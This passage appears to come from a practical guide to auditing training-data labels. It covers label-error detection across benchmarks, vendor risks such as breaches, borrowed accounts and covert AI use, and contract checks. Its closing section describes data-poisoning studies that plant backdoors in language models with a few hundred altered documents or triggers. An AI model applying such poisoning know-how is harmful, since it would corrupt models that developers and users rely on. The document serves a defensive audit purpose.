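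Estimating the ceiling directly was unreliable, so Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compared how well the two curves explained the models' answers. Suppose a label favours answer A, and five of ten weak models choose A but only one of ten strong models does. A curve with a ceiling of 1 cannot fall as models get stronger, so its best fit is almost flat at 30 percent. A curve with a ceiling of 0 can fall from 50 to 10 percent. The average log-likelihood, a measure of fit, is about −0.61 for the flat curve and −0.51 for the falling one. The difference of +0.10 is the item's suspicion score, and any score above zero is a reason to check the label.

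Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing models. After filtering, 19,164 items remained, and 874 of them were flagged because they had a score above zero. Labels were wrong for 98 percent of the 100 most suspicious items and 95 percent of the top 200. Of all 874 flagged items, 81 percent had labels that were wrong or a matter of opinion, compared with 3 percent of unflagged items.

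These percentages depend on who judged the labels wrong. GPT-5.4 supplied the reference labels after reading arguments from strong models on both sides. Land and Bikel reviewed by hand the items with scores above 0.05, except for the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, whose labels they assumed to be correct. They found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a label when "subjective" would have been a better verdict. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Leaving it out barely changed the ranking, but this does not rule out a mistake that most strong models share.

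A simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the label, comes fairly close, with 91.5 percent precision in the top 200. The curves are also only worth using with a large panel of models. Their precision in the top 100 fell to 90 percent with 29 models and to 71 percent with seven, which is below that of the simpler ranking.

The filter removed items on which every chatbot-type model gave the same answer, because they don't help measure differences in ability. On 27 of these items, the models' shared answer differed from the label, and a manual check found all 27 labels wrong or debatable. Conversely, the score may flag correct labels. Six items in GPQA Diamond scored above zero, apparently because weak models guessed while stronger ones converged on a tempting wrong answer. Reviewers should therefore check the labels that the score flags, and no label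 should be changed automatically.

### Three recent audits

RVL-CDIP, the document collection on which confident learning failed, contains 400,000 pages from the archives of tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories. Its creators published no definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. Seven undergraduates then checked every page over about two years, and the project lead reviewed each page they rejected or were unsure about. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the checkers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.74.

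They found that 10.5 percent of the labels were wrong. That total combines about 5.2 percent of pages that fitted none of the 16 categories, 3.8 percent that belonged in another category, and 1.5 percent that fitted more than one. The error rate was 1.5 percent for résumés and 31 percent for letters. Many of the letters were memos under the new definitions, so a different definition of "letter" would have changed the error rate.

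The full review also provides a rare check on an estimate made from a sample. Larson and colleagues had earlier checked 16,000 training pages and estimated an error rate of 9.8 percent, while the full review found 10.45 percent in the training data. The gap is small but hard to explain by chance. Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category see more borderline pages and notice patterns that are not visible in a sample. A sampling interval does not account for reviewers changing their minds about what counts as an error.

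*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) contains the most relevant audit for the running example. It examined HH-RLHF, a public set of preference comparisons from Anthropic. For each comparison, the team showed a language model a similar comparison with its label and measured how much this changed the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. Large shifts suggest that the two labels follow different standards. This method picked out 450 of the 8,552 test comparisons, which the team paired with similar comparisons that contradicted them and gave to Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but no person checked the labels.

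The 191 labels that Gemini faulted are best treated as candidates for human review, not as evidence that 2.2 percent of the 8,552 labels in the test set are wrong. Gemini also faulted 18.4 percent of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 31.5 percent of the suspicious ones. If Gemini's results were correct, the test set would contain well over 1,000 wrong labels, most of them not among the 191. But when Song and colleagues used two other companies' models to check the same cases, at least two of the three models confirmed only 118 of the errors, and all three confirmed only 38.

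*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the AI judges with a person. Guo, a researcher at Meta, studied image benchmarks whose creators deliberately kept pictures that models get wrong. This is a reasonable way to collect hard pictures, but it also collects mislabelled ones, because a model that recognises a mislabelled picture correctly is marked wrong. A full human relabelling of the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, found that 11.1 percent of labels were wrong. Among the pictures that all 66 classifiers in the study got wrong, the share was 61 percent.

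Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to check labels in two of these benchmarks and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, checked the labels of 200 ImageNet-Hard pictures from sources that had not been relabelled. The annotator could judge 143 of the labels and found 41 percent of those wrong. The two models missed about a third of these errors. In another benchmark, ImageNet-A, they caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that the annotator found.

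The annotator also missed 4 of 14 wrong labels in a test with known answers. Correcting for this raises the 41 percent to 57 percent, with an interval of 40 to 90 percent because the test had only 14 wrong labels. The correction worked less well for the AI judges. Their catch rate ranged from 40 to 72 percent across four sets of ImageNet pictures, and applying those rates to ImageNet-A gave an estimated error rate of 0 to 3 percent, while the annotator found 10 percent. A developer who measures an AI reviewer's accuracy on coding questions therefore can't assume it will be the same on medical ones.

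### What correction does to scores and rankings

The effect of correcting labels depends on whether the developer corrects the test data, the training data or both.

| Model and dataset | Correction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 on RVL-CDIP | Test labels | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| LayoutLMv3 on RVL-CDIP | Test and training labels | 94.8% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B on HH-RLHF | Training labels | 68.5% | 69.0% |
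| Best model on ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet pictures | Correct labels added, wrong ones still accepted | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Best model on ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet pictures | Only correct labels accepted | 64.3% | 65.3% |

Correcting the test labels lowered LayoutLMv3's accuracy, as the first row shows, because the model had learned the errors in the training data. On the 1,166 test pages that received a new label, it gave the old, wrong label 76 percent of the time and the right one 16 percent. The original test had counted those wrong labels as correct. After Larson and Leach corrected the test, a much simpler classifier, based on word counts and general image features, moved from fifth to second among the 15 models trained on RVL-CDIP. The leading models were so close that a few tenths of a point were enough to change their order. Every model retrained on corrected labels then gained more than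 two points in accuracy.

The gain on HH-RLHF was only half a point, and it came from a single training run for each version of the data. Song and colleagues got about two thirds of that gain by deleting suspicious pairs without using Gemini to check them. This suggests that a developer with a noisy preference dataset should not expect cleaning alone to improve its chatbot much. Repairs helped more on the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed, where the best version gained 3.5 points.

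The two rows for ImageNet-Hard show how much a model's score depends on the scoring rule. Adding correct labels while still accepting the old ones can only raise a score. The stricter rule rejects the wrong labels, so the best model lost credit where it had matched one. This nearly cancelled out the credit it gained on other answers, and its net gain of one point could be due to chance. No model in the top ten moved by more than two places. Wrong labels can therefore badly distort absolute scores while leaving the ranking mostly intact.

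Unusually high agreement with a benchmark's wrong labels can be a sign that a model was trained on the benchmark's items or tuned to the benchmark. Land and Bikel found that the 8-billion-weight version of the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with 78 percent of the suspicious labels in preference benchmarks, while similar models agreed with 38 percent. Its training data is not public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether either happened.

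A scoring error, rather than a wrong label, caused one of the largest changes in any recent audit. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examined nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases. The scoring program for one set of tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Correcting the program raised the scores of three models by more than 80 percentage points each, with no change to the answers or labels.

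### Inherited errors and items without a right answer

Developers often build new datasets from old ones, and errors in the old datasets carry over. Land and Bikel traced a physics question about a hawk dropping its prey through three datasets. The original answer was 209.1 metres. When the creators of a second dataset turned the question into multiple choice, they marked 198.7 metres as correct. The creators of a third dataset used that answer to decide which of two model responses was better, and both responses were wrong.

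Such errors can also enter a model's instructions. In one benchmark on bankruptcy law, Xiao and Cai found that a program had calculated some amounts inconsistently with its own legal rules. Later tasks gave models these amounts as steps that were already solved. Rerunning the program produces the same wrong amounts, so getting the same result is not evidence that they are right. A provenance record shows which other datasets contain data copied from the faulty one and need the same repair.

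Some items are ambiguous, so changing the label cannot fix them. A widely used school maths question asks what a carriage costs if the first paid hour is $15 and each hour after that is "twice the cost". The answer for three hours is $75 if every later hour costs $30, and $105 if the price keeps doubling. Land and Bikel recommend removing such items from tests, where a single answer decides the score, but consider them less harmful in training data, where the noise averages out over many examples.

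Searching for identical items with different labels is an easy way to find more wrong labels. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of such items in a benchmark on whether AI agents had broken a policy. No model can match every label in such a group, but the conflict alone does not show which label is wrong. The summaries shown to the model may have left out the detail that distinguished the cases. In a preference dataset, two identical pairs with opposite labels may simply reflect two people's different tastes.

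### When the audit is at fault

Auditors make mistakes too. Xiao and Cai rejected one of their own proposed corrections after rereading the source. Two independent human relabellings of ImageNet reached the same verdict on the original label for only 86 percent of pictures, and their estimates of the error rate were 11.1 percent and 15.7 percent. The risk of a wrong correction is another reason to keep the original labels.

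Reviewers may also accept existing labels too readily. Guo's annotator and the students who checked RVL-CDIP all saw the original labels. A visible label can sway the person judging it, as in the New York experiment with GPT-4's suggestions, so these checks probably missed some errors. For one of the ImageNet relabellings, people instead marked every noticeable object from scratch. This takes more work because the reviewer has to repeat the whole task.

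Software faults are harder to notice. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five kinds they found in their own work. They were testing whether small changes in wording affected models' scores on safety benchmarks, but some of the faults could also occur when checking labels. In one case, the reworded questions never reached the models because one program made the changes and another ignored them. Their repair introduced a new fault that made the measured effect exactly zero. They discovered the new fault only by looking at the raw outputs for individual cases.

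A label audit can fail in the same way. If a script loads the wrong version of the file, it may report that every label is fine. The developer can test for this by reversing 50 labels in a copy of the data and running the whole audit on it. An audit that finds none of them is broken, and one that finds 45 has a measured catch rate of 90 percent for errors of that kind. The rate for real mistakes will probably be lower because many of the reversed labels, like easy gold items, will involve clear-cut cases.

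## Checking a labelling vendor

A developer that finds many wrong labels will ask the vendor who made them and how. The vendor can answer reliably only if it knows who actually did the work, has kept its records safe and has no strong reason to hide the problem. The developer therefore has to check the vendor as well as the labels, ideally before the first batch arrives.

### Layers of companies

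In March 2026 the Dutch research organisation SOMO published Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, which counted at least 30 companies that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The true numbers are probably higher because the count relies on public sources, and Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. The wider market for collecting and labelling data has almost 500 firms.

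Twenty of the 30 suppliers have their headquarters in the United States, but much of the work happens in poorer countries. Germany's development agency, GIZ (2026), describes how companies spread this work across jurisdictions. The resulting layers hide what happens at the lowest level and distance the responsible company from the labellers' workplaces.

The vendor in the running example promises 100 annotators. It might employ 40 itself and pass the other 60,000 comparisons to an outsourcing firm abroad, which then recruits 20 of its 60 annotators through a crowd platform. The developer would still receive 100 annotator codes in the same format. But only the crowd platform could identify who made 20,000 of the labels, and the developer has no contract with that platform and may never have heard of it.

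Workers at the other end of the chain often know just as little. According to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, the expert marketplace Mercor did not tell its workers whose models they were training. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) had to piece together its picture of the industry from desk research, questionnaires and records that workers obtained by using their legal right to see data about themselves. A customer can instead demand a list of subcontractors, but it has to do so before signing, while it still has bargaining power.

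Buyers sometimes rely on a cloud company's recommendation instead. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends labelling vendors it has screened. Silva found that the marketplace's promotional material mentions cybersecurity, technology controls and non-disclosure agreements. This information about the vendor is useful, but it does not identify the people who will work on a particular order.

### The Mercor breach

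Mercor pays engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce training data. It installed one of the malicious versions of LiteLLM that attackers published on 24 March 2026. Mercor has confirmed much less about the consequences than the hackers have claimed.

Mercor confirmed on 2 April that it was among thousands of firms affected and that outside investigators were at work, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, Mercor told its experts that the investigation was over, that the incident had affected their personal information, and that they could get free credit monitoring. The notice wrongly describes LiteLLM as a code scanning tool; the scanner was Trivy, which the attackers had used to reach LiteLLM. The error is minor, but it is a reason to compare a vendor's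 account of an incident with other accounts.

The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) divides the total into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. It presents the total as Mercor's finding but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers. Nolan reports the four terabytes only as the hackers' claim, which is the safer reading.

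Mercor's customers were more worried about their own secrets. The Next Web, drawing on a *Wired* report, reports that the thieves may have obtained several competing laboratories' data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies at once. No company has publicly confirmed such a loss.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after a data breach. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Anthropic, another customer, made no public comment at the time. The companies may have had different amounts at stake, so their reactions are a poor guide to how bad the breach was.

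Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed the first class action on 1 April on behalf of more than 40,000 people, alleging that Mercor had failed to protect them from identity theft. By 23 April there were at least seven suits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed job interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Some also accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the results with clients. Mercor strongly disputes what it calls speculative claims. Bloomberg Law reports another suit that also names LiteLLM and Delve, a company that helps others obtain security certificates. The suit relies partly on an Illinois law that requires employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews.

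The commercial damage to Mercor looks limited. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that by July the company had lost Meta but still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. Mercor was telling investors that it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October. Those talks were at an early stage, but buyers should not assume that a vendor will be careful in order to protect its reputation.

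Public discussion has focused on what the thieves copied. Because the malware collected passwords and access keys, a buyer should also ask whether anyone could have used them to change labels before delivery. Nightly signed hashes of the labelling log would rule out edits made after signing. Without them, the buyer has to rely on the vendor's assurance that the labels weren't changed.

### Documents open to anyone

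A vendor can leak data through careless file sharing. In June 2025 *Business Insider* reported that Scale AI had kept thousands of pages of project documents for customers including Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked "confidential", and others listed workers' contact details. Scale AI said it would investigate and had disabled public sharing.

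Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files, which is arguably worse. If a stranger had changed one sentence in the labelling instructions, every annotator who followed the new version would have unknowingly produced wrong labels.

The best protection is to give the vendor less material that could leak. The developer can remove names and addresses from the prompts, then serve comparisons one at a time from its own system so that the vendor never holds the full file. It can also keep the answers to gold items on its own servers. The instructions are harder to protect because 100 people need to read them. The developer can give each vendor a copy with slightly different examples, so that it can tell whose copy leaked. Annotators should be able to read the instructions but not edit them, and the developer should keep a signed original to compare with the version on screen.

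### Borrowed accounts and spam

Scale AI's platform Outlier pays people at rates customary in their country, so a verified account from a rich country is worth money to someone in a poor one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes the resulting black market, in which account holders sell their accounts or let someone else do the tasks and split the pay.

Two reporters tested this market under false names. When they advertised for someone to work on an account in return for 40 percent of the earnings, six people in Kenya discussed the offer. One showed images of work on an Italian account, and another said the platform had blocked 40 of his accounts. The reporters also tried to buy an account for $70. They paid the $70 and another $30, and the seller asked for $50 more, but they never received the account.

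The investigation shows that the market exists and that some sellers are swindlers, but not how many labels come from borrowed accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts. Outlier did not directly answer whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work.

The vendor tested and trained the registered person and bound them to secrecy, so its assurances about qualifications don't apply to a substitute, even one who labels just as well. If four people share one account, their work is also recorded under one code. An investigator might then see a single annotator with average accuracy when three of the four are excellent and the other clicks at random.

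Paying the same rate for the same task everywhere would remove much of the incentive for this trade, though it would raise the vendor's costs. Scale AI instead bases pay on skills, project details and location, according to its statement in The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*.

Spam is a cruder problem. *Inc.* magazine reported in June 2025 that unqualified contributors had flooded a Scale AI project for Google's chatbot Bard with poor work. Scale AI disputed the report and said its safeguards removed spam before delivery. A vendor can limit the damage by checking new annotators early. In the running example, an annotator who clicks at random spoils 1 percent of the order if nobody checks their work until the end, but only 0.05 percent if the vendor checks their first 50 labels before assigning more.

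### Covert use of AI

The best-known estimate of crowd workers' use of AI is now old, dating from 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke data and a program that detects model-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model. The study covered only a few dozen people and one task that chatbots do particularly well. In a later experiment, the researchers and their colleagues found a rate of about 30 percent, which fell by roughly half when they asked workers not to use models and made copying and pasting difficult.

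Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) report a newer figure in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*. They asked people on a survey platform directly, and 34 percent said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. The true share may be higher, since some people will not have admitted it.

All of these studies concern writing tasks. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing, so annotators may be less tempted to hand the task to a chatbot. But it also leaves no text to examine, and a good chatbot will answer most easy gold items correctly.

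A buyer can look for covert use by comparing annotators' choices with a chatbot's. Suppose a group working under supervision agrees with a popular chatbot on 75 percent of pairs, while annotator 037 agrees with it on 95 percent of 1,000 pairs. Chance alone would rarely move a figure of 75 percent by more than 3 points in a sample that size. If the annotator copied the chatbot on a share q of the pairs and worked normally on the rest, then

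q + 0.75 × (1 − q) = 0.95,

which gives q = 0.8, or about 800 copied labels.

This calculation assumes that the annotator used the same chatbot and that the pairs were equally difficult. A careful annotator might also agree with a good chatbot because both are usually right. The result is a reason to ask the annotator to explain some choices, but dismissing anyone on the number alone would be unfair.

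### When a rival buys the vendor

In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, which also worked for Meta's competitors. Google soon stopped working with Scale AI, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy and data. Silva cites reports that Google had provided about $150 million, or around 20 percent, of Scale AI's revenue, and adds that other customers left too. A month later, Scale AI announced that it would cut 14 percent of its workforce, affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors.

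Scale AI told SOMO that it remains an independent company and that no evidence links Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities. The order of events does not prove that the lost contracts caused the job cuts. But Google's reaction makes sense whatever Meta could see, because a customer can do little to check what a vendor's owner can learn about the customer's projects.

Outsiders also have difficulty telling who still uses a vendor. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), an announcement from the Austrian privacy group noyb, lists Google among Scale AI's customers more than a year after the two companies reportedly split. Either Google returned or the list is out of date.

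Many vendors serve several rivals even without an ownership link. Tech Policy Press, summarising SOMO's research, reports that Appen works for all of the five technology companies except Google. When laboratories share a vendor, one breach can expose them all. They may also share annotators, who can carry habits learned under one company's instructions into another company's data.

Vendors depend on their customers too. Silva found cases where one client provided between 14 and 48 percent of a vendor's revenue. When Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, Appen lost a customer worth about 30 percent of its revenue. It had to cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees. A vendor that depends this heavily on one customer has a reason to hide a bad batch of labels from it.

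In the running example, the developer could give 60,000 comparisons to one vendor and 40,000 to another, with 2,000 pairs sent to both. The shared pairs add 2 percent to the labelling cost and show whether the vendors interpret the instructions the same way. If one vendor fails or a competitor buys it, the other can take over. But two companies would then hold sensitive material. Whichever arrangement it chooses, the developer should own the instructions, qualification tests and gold items, since a replacement vendor will need them.

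### Pay, deadlines and label quality

It seems obvious that underpaid, hurried people make worse labels. The evidence is patchier than the confidence with which people say so.

Work by Harvey and colleagues and by Klie and colleagues suggests that the case for clear instructions and training is fairly good. The evidence for higher pay is weaker. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the “Performance of Crowds”*, found that Mechanical Turk workers who were paid more did more work, but not more accurate work. Their tasks were simple, so the result may not apply to a lawyer comparing two long answers. Better pay might also help a vendor attract and keep skilled people, which a short experiment would not detect.

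Evidence about time pressure comes mostly from workers' accounts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a freelance communications expert whose client drastically cut the time allowed for each task. The platform withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and the workforce on the project tripled. From her account, we can see why workers might rush, but nobody measured whether the labels got worse.

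Bonuses can have a similar effect. Outlier offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. 200 comparisons take less than seven hours at two minutes each, but more than 33 hours at ten minutes each, in which case a worker could earn the bonus only by skipping some of the reading. An auditor needs to know how long the task normally takes before judging such a scheme.

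The developer could answer this question for its own order during the pilot. It could randomly assign 50 annotators to work under a two-minute limit and let the other 50 take as long as they need, paying both groups by the hour. With 50 gold items per person, a five-point difference in accuracy would probably be easy to detect.

Research on working conditions cannot replace such a test, because it does not show how many labels were wrong. It still matters, because people deserve decent treatment. The Fairwork project, which rates platforms on how they treat workers, has assessed four of the vendors on SOMO's list. All four scored below 5 out of 10, and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen replied that it has since raised its rates to at least the local minimum wage, and Scale AI called parts of the assessment subjective. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig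 Workers* reports accusations of exploitation, underpayment and wage theft against outsourcing companies.

Working conditions also affect whether annotators report problems. In April 2026 Meta ended its contract with the outsourcing firm Sama, after Sama workers in Kenya said they had to watch intimate footage recorded with Meta's smart glasses. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Workers' advocates suspect Meta was punishing the firm because its staff had spoken out. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, but other annotators may well conclude that they could lose their jobs for complaining. That is bad for buyers, because annotators are often the first to notice that a tool is broken or an instruction makes no sense.

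### Identity checks and screen recordings

Vendors check workers' faces and record their screens to catch people who use someone else's account or secretly use AI. These checks help link a label to a person, but they also produce the kinds of files that plaintiffs in the lawsuits accuse Mercor of exposing.

On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. They concern tracking software, repeated biometric checks and unanswered requests from workers for their own data. Two went to Austria and one each to France, Italy and the Netherlands, according to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026). Scale AI has no main base in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

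According to the complaints, up to 19 trackers monitored workers on Outlier and recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a group that studies platform work, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of a whole work session. Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* lists trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook among those noyb identified. Workers also had to send identity documents and videos of their faces to Persona, a verification company, several times without being told why. Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and none received an answer.

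Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and inaccurate. It says that it discloses its practices, that workers consent to them, and that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly. It also says that workers turn on the separate screen-recording tool themselves, and that it does not sell their personal data.

Outlier's own policies complicate this defence. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the notice on screen monitoring uses "legitimate interests" rather than consent as its legal basis, which requires weighing the company's needs against the workers' rights. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then they cannot do paid work on projects that require it. The privacy policy also describes sharing personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing.

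These tools differ greatly in how useful they are to an audit. A TikTok advertising tracker, for example, does not help show who made a label, so a vendor could remove it without making its labels harder to trace.

Face checks are harder to judge. In the black market that AlgorithmWatch investigated, the real owner of the identity document often cooperates, so one check at sign-up proves little. Repeating the check during the work is more likely to expose a substitute, but repeated checks are among the things noyb objects to. The owner could also pass each check and then let the substitute resume the work. A reasonable compromise is to check at a few random times, tell workers why, and store only the date and result. Outlier's policy allows it to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact with the company.

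Screen recordings can reveal a chatbot in another window, but not one on the worker's phone. They also create extra copies of the client's secrets, which the monitoring is meant to protect. Outlier's tool takes an image about once a minute. At two minutes per comparison, the running example would produce about 200,000 images, many of them showing the developer's confidential prompts and answers. Outlier says it normally deletes images after seven days, but if the work lasted eight weeks, the vendor would still hold about 25,000 at any time.

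Even large technology companies struggle to keep such records private. In June 2026 Meta paused a programme that collected detailed data on its employees' computer activity after the data became visible throughout the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). For most orders, recording a small random share of sessions and deleting the images after review would deter much of the cheating at far less risk.

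### Before signing the contract

The developer in the running example should start with questions that the vendor can answer with documents.

| Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Who will supply the 100 annotators? | Every subcontractor and platform, with countries and numbers of people |
| How does the vendor know who is at the keyboard? | Number of accounts closed for sharing in the past year, and how the vendor found them |
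| May annotators use AI? | The written rule and the results of any tests for covert use |
| Who owns the vendor, and which rivals does it serve? | List of major shareholders, and an explanation of how it separates clients' projects and staff |
| What do annotators earn for all the time they spend? | Payments and total hours for a random sample, including training and waiting |
| What personal data does the vendor keep? | Retention periods and proof of recent deletions |
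| What happened in its last security incident? | The notices it sent to customers, with dates |

Runyon (2025) advises buyers to map every tier of subcontractors and document how workers are protected down to the second and third tiers. Buyers also need this information to trace a label. A vendor's answers need interpretation. For example, a large platform that has closed no accounts for account sharing is more likely to have missed the problem than avoided it. A security certificate is also worth requesting, though it does not cover most of these questions.

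The contract should then cover the following points:

- The vendor may not add a subcontractor without written permission.
- It delivers the full record for every label and keeps the key that links annotator codes to real people.
- The developer may interview annotators and have anyone it chooses relabel a sample.
- The vendor reports a suspected breach within 72 hours, even if it does not yet know what was taken.
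- The developer may leave without penalty if a competitor buys a stake in the vendor.
- Annotators are paid for the time the work really takes, and may report problems directly to the developer despite any confidentiality agreement.
- The vendor replaces bad labels at its own expense and deletes the developer's material when the work ends.

The deadline for reporting breaches matters because investigations are slow. Mercor emailed its experts about the incident in early April, but its notice with the investigation's results came 93 days after the malicious release. A developer that hears early can change its passwords and stop sending data while the vendor works out what happened.

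Vendor staff should have only the access their work requires. Each annotator sees only the pair they are labelling and cannot download files in bulk. Their account expires when the project ends. The vendor's managers can see progress and quality scores, but not the answers to the developer's hidden gold items.

### Checks during the work

The developer should keep some gold items secret from the vendor. It could give the vendor 25 per annotator to manage quality and hide another 25 of similar difficulty in each annotator's work. If annotators average 96 percent on the vendor's items and 76 percent on the hidden ones, someone has probably leaked the answers.

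The developer should also speak to some of the annotators. In an unrecorded 15-minute video call, an annotator can show identification and explain three of their recent choices. If impostors are using 10 of the 100 accounts, calling 20 annotators chosen at random has about a 90 percent chance of reaching at least one impostor, while calling 10 has about a 67 percent chance. Some impostors will pass the check, so these figures are upper limits on the chance of detecting one.

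Payment and login records can reveal problems that a call does not. Several annotators paid through the same payment account may be from one family, or they may be one person running a business. An annotator login in use 20 hours a day almost certainly has more than one user. The vendor can run these checks and report the results by annotator code, so the developer does not need anyone's bank details.

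One bad annotator is a reason to quarantine that person's labels and check the rest more closely. The developer should stop the whole order if the vendor refuses to identify a subcontractor, cannot produce the records behind delivered labels, or has changed them without explanation. It should also stop if many annotators' scores on the hidden gold items collapse at once, or if attackers may have been able to edit the data. Stopping means sending no new pairs, cancelling the vendor's access and keeping every file already delivered. The developer should postpone any deletion the contract requires until it has copies of the logs, because they may be the only way to tell which labels are still usable.

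## Detecting deliberately corrupted labels and data

Most label checks are designed to catch people who are careless or cut corners. Someone who poisons a dataset may do nearly all the work properly and change only the items that matter to them, so their average scores can look normal. Whether a check catches them depends on what they can access and how much they need to change.

### Who could tamper

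| Who | What they can change | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator | Their own labels (1,000 in the running example), but not the prompts or answers | Hidden gold items and other people's labels for the same pairs |
| The vendor's staff | Any label before delivery, the instructions, and who labels which pair | Relabelling by people the vendor did not choose |
| An intruder | Whatever the stolen account can reach, possibly including the developer's filtering script | Hashes and logs stored where the intruder cannot edit them |
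| The owner of a scraped website | Text and pictures on their own pages, until the developer downloads them | Hashes from whoever first compiled the list of pages |
| A visitor to someone else's website | Comments and other posts | Filters, and the same text turning up on many sites |

An annotator has little power over the dataset but doesn't need to break into anything to corrupt it. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious annotator who can change only labels as arguably the most realistic threat to preference data. A dishonest manager at the vendor could do more damage, for example by assigning particular pairs to an accomplice.

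### The 250-document study

Attackers often poison training data to plant a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase or feature, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker wanted. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a very large model, that share would be an enormous amount of text, so the model's size seemed to offer some protection.

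Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 altered documents to the training data to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

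The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where developers often use material from contractors. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 altered examples were enough to make this work more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

A likely reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so adding a billion more of them does little to teach the model how it should respond to the trigger.

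Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) partly answered the question about harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where a backdoor that caused a harmful action survived later training on clean data. With 0.1 percent of the original training text poisoned, a model with 4 billion weights took the action at least once in 32 attempts on 93 percent of test prompts, compared with 13 percent for a model with 600 million weights. A different kind of trigger worked on only about 10 percent of prompts, even in the larger model. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the text took about 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, though the attack still worked occasionally when the poisoned share was 200 times smaller.

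### Tampering with scraped web pages

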